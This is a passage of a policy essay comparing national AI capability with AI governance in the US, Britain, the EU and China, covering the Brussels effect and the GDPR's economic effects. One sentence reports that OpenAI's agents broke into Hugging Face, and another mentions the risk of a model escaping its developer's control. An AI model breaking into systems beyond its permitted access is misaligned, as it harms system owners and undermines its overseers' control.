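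How useful the evaluators are will depend on what they can see, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and whether the company has to stop when they object. Companies can also withdraw voluntary pledges, and several have withdrawn their promises to pause. In July the Future of Life Institute noted that developers who called for an industry-wide pause made it conditional on their main competitors stopping at the same time. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a company can stop briefly without its competitors.

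## Why would capability and governance rise together or come apart?

A government that hosts AI developers can learn about their models early and has more power over the developers, but it has more to lose if its rules slow them down. A government that hosts none can still influence developers that want to sell in its market. These pressures act at the same time, which may be why the correlation between capability and governance varies so much across indexes.

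### What a government gains by hosting developers

Officials in a country that hosts AI companies can talk to the people who build the models, and hire some of them. They can also enforce the law more easily against a company whose staff, offices and data centres are in their jurisdiction. The country may also face new risks first, which gives it a reason to act before others.

The American response to Claude Mythos fits this account. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and it appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting. Less than two months after the announcement, the Trump administration, which had repealed most of its predecessor's AI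 rules, set up voluntary testing of new models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Hosting also gave the US government a power that others lack, to have models withdrawn outside its own market. Its export control order made Anthropic withdraw its frontier models for 19 days that summer, and European customers lost access too. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model only from the EU market.

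But a government may not use the information and power it has. The US has hosted most of the leading developers throughout the period covered here, and Congress still hasn't passed a law specifically for them. Hosting these developers better explains why American officials could act quickly over Mythos than what they chose to do.

### How Britain got access to American models

Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research, though only DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

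Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the British and American institutes test models through companies located in their countries. For Britain, these have to include American companies with a London office, because *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts Britain as hosting no frontier developer.

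DeepMind probably helped Britain by giving London a large pool of AI researchers and officials who already knew the industry. But the British institute's best-known result of 2026 concerns an Anthropic model, so a country can test a developer's models without being the developer's home. Money and an early start may have mattered more. Britain had the laboratory, the money and the agreements at almost the same time, so we can't tell from its case which was essential.

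Access hasn't led to binding rules for developers either. The mapping lists 12 binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on a company for providing a general-purpose model. A government that relies on companies' goodwill for access might even hesitate to legislate, in case the companies cooperate less.

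### The fear of losing a lead

Competition can make a government loosen its rules even if it takes the risks seriously. Suppose one country delays its developers for safety reasons and a rival doesn't. The rival may catch up and release equally dangerous models, which the careful country can't control. The careful country would then have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

American officials cited international competition as a reason to reduce AI regulation in 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed in Trump's first week back in office, revoked policies that it called barriers to innovation so that the US could "retain global leadership". The preamble to July's AI Action Plan quotes Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning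 the AI Race’ action plan*. In December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited the "race with adversaries" to argue against state AI laws.

The stated reasons for these orders may be excuses, and the president had other motives too. He also used the orders to object to "ideological bias" in AI models, and the December order singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. He would probably have repealed some of Biden's policies even if China had no AI industry. Biden also faced competition from China, yet he required developers to report their safety tests.

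Trump's order on testing new AI models is better evidence, because competition changed a specific rule. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing, telling reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the version he signed in June allowed 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

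If the American lead over China is four to eight months, a 90-day delay in releasing a model equals about three-eighths to three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day delay equals an eighth to a quarter. The lead would shrink by less than that, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials review the current one. The delay hurts its sales more than its progress. A later release also gives competitors less time to train their own models on the new model's answers.

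If the argument is right, American rules should loosen when the lead shrinks. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought China closer to the United States than it had been for some time, but American policy then tightened slightly. In September Trump signed the voluntary accord with developers, and Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so worry about accidents may have outweighed worry about China.

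Competition still seems to limit how far the Trump administration will go in regulating AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encourages "self-policing" and has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

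### Why would leading developers ask for rules?

Some leading AI companies have supported stricter rules, which would be surprising if rules only slowed them down. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, and Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators.

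Competition can explain this too. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but a law slows them all. An American law can't slow all Chinese companies, although it can apply to those that sell in the US. That may be why Amodei's plan also includes global cooperation.

Anthropic's proposal would exempt start-ups, which doesn't fit well with sceptics' suspicion that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out. The proposal builds on a framework that covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

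The draft does serve Anthropic's interests in other ways. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. None of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 caused harm on that scale, though a judge would be considering future risk.

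Voters may also push a host country towards stricter rules. More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hosting probably contributed, since people who live near data centres have to put up with them. But the question combined data centres with AI, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted rules for frontier models.

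### The Brussels effect

A large buyer can set rules for a technology that it doesn't build. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after noticing that companies and governments around the world were adopting EU standards without any treaty requiring them to. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarises the conditions it needs:

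- The market is too large for companies to ignore.
- Regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies can't escape by moving, because the rules follow the customers.
- Making a separate version for the regulated market costs more than using one version everywhere.

The effect can work through companies or governments. Brookings gives the example of websites that ask all visitors for consent to cookies because that is simpler than running a separate process for Europeans. Multinational companies that already follow EU rules may then want other countries to adopt similar laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) influenced a Californian law in 2018 and a Brazilian one in 2020.

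Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, and distinguishes voluntary copying of EU rules from EU rules that already apply abroad. An American company that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying a law that covers it. Its compliance shows a wider Brussels effect only if it also follows the Act's rules for customers in Texas or Japan.

### Do AI companies apply European rules everywhere?

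The last condition is the most doubtful for AI, and the mapping describes two opposing views on it. In one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers, which is cheap because the model is the expensive part. In the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the Code will in effect follow it worldwide.

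Each view seems right about some duties. A developer can't usefully protect the European copy of a model's weights while leaving the American copy exposed, and the results of a test for dangerous abilities apply wherever people use the model. But the developer can easily limit other measures to Europe, such as labelling generated images or appointing a representative to answer the regulator's letters. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

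The Thomson Reuters Foundation has the largest dataset on what companies disclose about AI. Among the 2,973 companies it studied, 47% of those that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

The 47% comes to only about 96 companies, or 3% of the total, because only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those frameworks refer to the Act. Hajdari says nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal duty to follow it, but a foreign headquarters doesn't exempt a company that sells AI in the EU. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company changed anything because of it.

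Companies could also respond to strict rules by delaying or withholding releases, as Meta sometimes has. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research centre GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, compared with 11% for the four companies together. The four companies delayed or withheld none of their public releases in the first five months of 2026. Developers evidently want the European market enough to accept its rules most of the time.

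A large market helps only if AI developers' own governments let them sell there. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict Europe's access to frontier AI more than regulation does. The EU cannot make the US government lift an export order, and it has no equivalent models of its own.

### Which countries copied the AI Act?

Before the EU adopted the Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) described in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* how it might spread through both companies and governments. Crum describes them as particularly confident about its influence. CEPA, a think tank, surveyed other countries' plans and found that few governments have copied the Act so far.

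| Country | Response to the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Norway | Bringing the Act into national law |
| South Korea | Passed its own general AI law, with a computing threshold but maximum fines of about €21,000 |
| Peru | Passed AI laws that echo the Act, with weak oversight |
| Brazil | Senate passed a similar bill in late 2024; still in committee in July 2026 |
| Canada | Similar bill lapsed in January 2025 |
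| Switzerland | Rejected the Act's approach and is adjusting existing laws |
| Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, UK | Chose guidance, existing laws or lighter rules |

Norway is a weak example of EU influence because it belongs to the European Economic Area and normally has to adopt EU single-market law. South Korea is a better example because, in the mapping, only it and the EU combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold that triggers obligations. But Korea left out the EU's demanding pre-launch checks and set much smaller financial penalties.

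Other governments have had time to copy the EU's AI Act, but few seem to have done so. California passed its privacy law about two years after the EU adopted the GDPR, and the AI Act is now older than that. CEPA says the Act's complexity and up-front costs have discouraged other governments. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Mok adds that many countries now want their own language models and AI companies, so they have less reason to import rules designed for large foreign companies. The EU also weakened its own example by postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

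Crum expects regulators to borrow parts of one another's rules and adapt them as they learn, because nobody yet knows which rules work. The Korean law looks more like this selective borrowing than like the wholesale copying that followed the GDPR. The EU can therefore lead in regulating its own market without other governments following it.

### Do strict rules hold capability back?

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report *The Future of European Competitiveness* that regulation was holding back European technology companies. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. These counts show why a small company might struggle, but they don't measure how much business Europe has lost.

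The best causal evidence comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Economists have compared outcomes before and after that date, in some cases using American companies to estimate what would have happened without the law.

| Study | Data | Estimated effect of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018 working paper) | Venture capital deals in the EU and the US | 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU, and 39.6% less money in an average deal |
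| Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) | 4.1 million apps on Google Play | About a third of apps left, and the number of new apps fell by half |
| Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) | Companies' use of cloud computing in the EU and the US | 26% less data stored and 15% less computing, as if data cost about 20% more |

The studies use different data and all find substantial negative effects, so the claim that strict rules can reduce investment and innovation is well supported. Their numbers are harder to apply to frontier AI. The investment study covers only the first months of the GDPR, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved. Many of the apps that left may have had few users. Storing less personal data was also partly the purpose of the GDPR, so not all of the 26% reduction is a loss.

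GovAI's study counts 68 delays or non-releases of AI products in the EU and UK, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any, but its data end before the Commission could fine model developers. Britain has broadly similar data protection law but a lower rate of delays and non-releases (7%). GovAI attributes the lower rate to less aggressive enforcement and faster guidance. If GovAI is right, regulators can reduce the delays and non-releases a law causes without changing its text.

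Late releases hurt European users and the companies that build on these models, but they are weak evidence of whether Europeans could have built a frontier model themselves.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

The AI Act can't have caused a gap that existed before it. Draghi's report, published weeks after the Act entered into force, says that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the US. The GDPR is old enough to have contributed, but so are several other causes:

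- **Capital:** the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the US and 40% for China, according to Draghi.
- **Energy:** European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centres.
- **Computing power:** the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power.
- **Fragmented markets:** a start-up that expands across Europe has to deal with different languages, tax systems and company laws.

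Capital seems the most important of these for frontier models, because a developer with enough money can buy chips and rent data centres abroad. DeepMind's history supports this. It was founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google four years later. It then became a leading developer with American money, and remained one after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect. The law may have been harder on laboratories without a wealthy parent company.

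These explanations overlap with the effects of regulation. If the GDPR discouraged venture investment, it caused some of the shortage of capital. EU law can also reduce fragmentation, because one AI Act is easier to follow than 27 national ones. The evidence fits a moderate version of Draghi's claim, in which rules made an existing disadvantage worse, but it doesn't show that Europe would have had a frontier developer without those rules.

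### China has both strong capability and early rules

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. China had already introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media in January 2023. The generative AI measures require companies to keep illegal content out of public services and uphold "core socialist values". Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

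China has since come within months of the American frontier, so binding rules don't necessarily prevent a country from catching up. But these rules mostly control what a chatbot tells the public, and the government softened them before they took effect. The April 2023 draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while under the final text they only have to take measures to improve that data. The final text also exempts models that a company hasn't offered to the public.

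The softening fits the competition argument, and the remaining controls fit the hosting argument. The Chinese government has great power over its AI developers and uses it more for political control than to prevent catastrophes. This is also why China would score so differently on an index of binding rules than on an index of rights.

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, follows the same priorities. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts this network as a national institution, and Singer and colleagues call it the China AI Safety and Development Association. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Some of its members tested models, but the association itself didn't, and it placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

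Singer and colleagues think several of the network's leaders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports it mainly to take part in global discussions. The network depends on China's AI capability in one respect, because other countries have more reason to talk to China about frontier risks now that it has models near the frontier. But the network may have taken on more domestic work since their study in June 2025.

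### What would tell these explanations apart?

France and Germany would make a good test of how hosting a frontier developer affects governance. They have the same EU law and similar incomes, and neither is a host by the mapping's definition. If Mistral trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, France would become a host and Germany would not. If hosting helps governance, French officials should then get earlier access to models and recruit more specialists than German officials. If competition matters more, France should press harder than Germany to loosen the AI Act. Mok notes that people in both countries already call the Act too burdensome, so the test would have to measure how the difference between the countries changes after France becomes a host.

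Researchers could test the competition argument in the US by comparing changes in its AI rules with changes in its lead over China, provided they separate the effect of the lead from that of accidents. If Washington loosened its rules after a strong Chinese release, with no serious accident around the same time, that would support the argument, while continued tightening would weaken it. July 2026 was a poor test because a Chinese advance and a serious accident happened at the same time.

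The Brussels effect should be visible in AI models. When the Commission first makes a developer add a safeguard, researchers can check whether the version sold in the US or Japan has it too. This test requires a safeguard that the developer could have limited to Europe and that no other government had asked for.

The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules makes it possible to test whether they were holding back investment. Companies that make recruitment software have 16 more months to comply, though developers of general-purpose models got no extension. If the rules were holding back investment, the recruitment software companies should have attracted more of it after July 2026, compared with similar companies in Britain. GovAI's data could also help test whether the AI Act is delaying releases, because Britain has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If the Act is delaying them,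 the gap between the EU's 11% and Britain's 7% should widen now that the Commission can impose fines.
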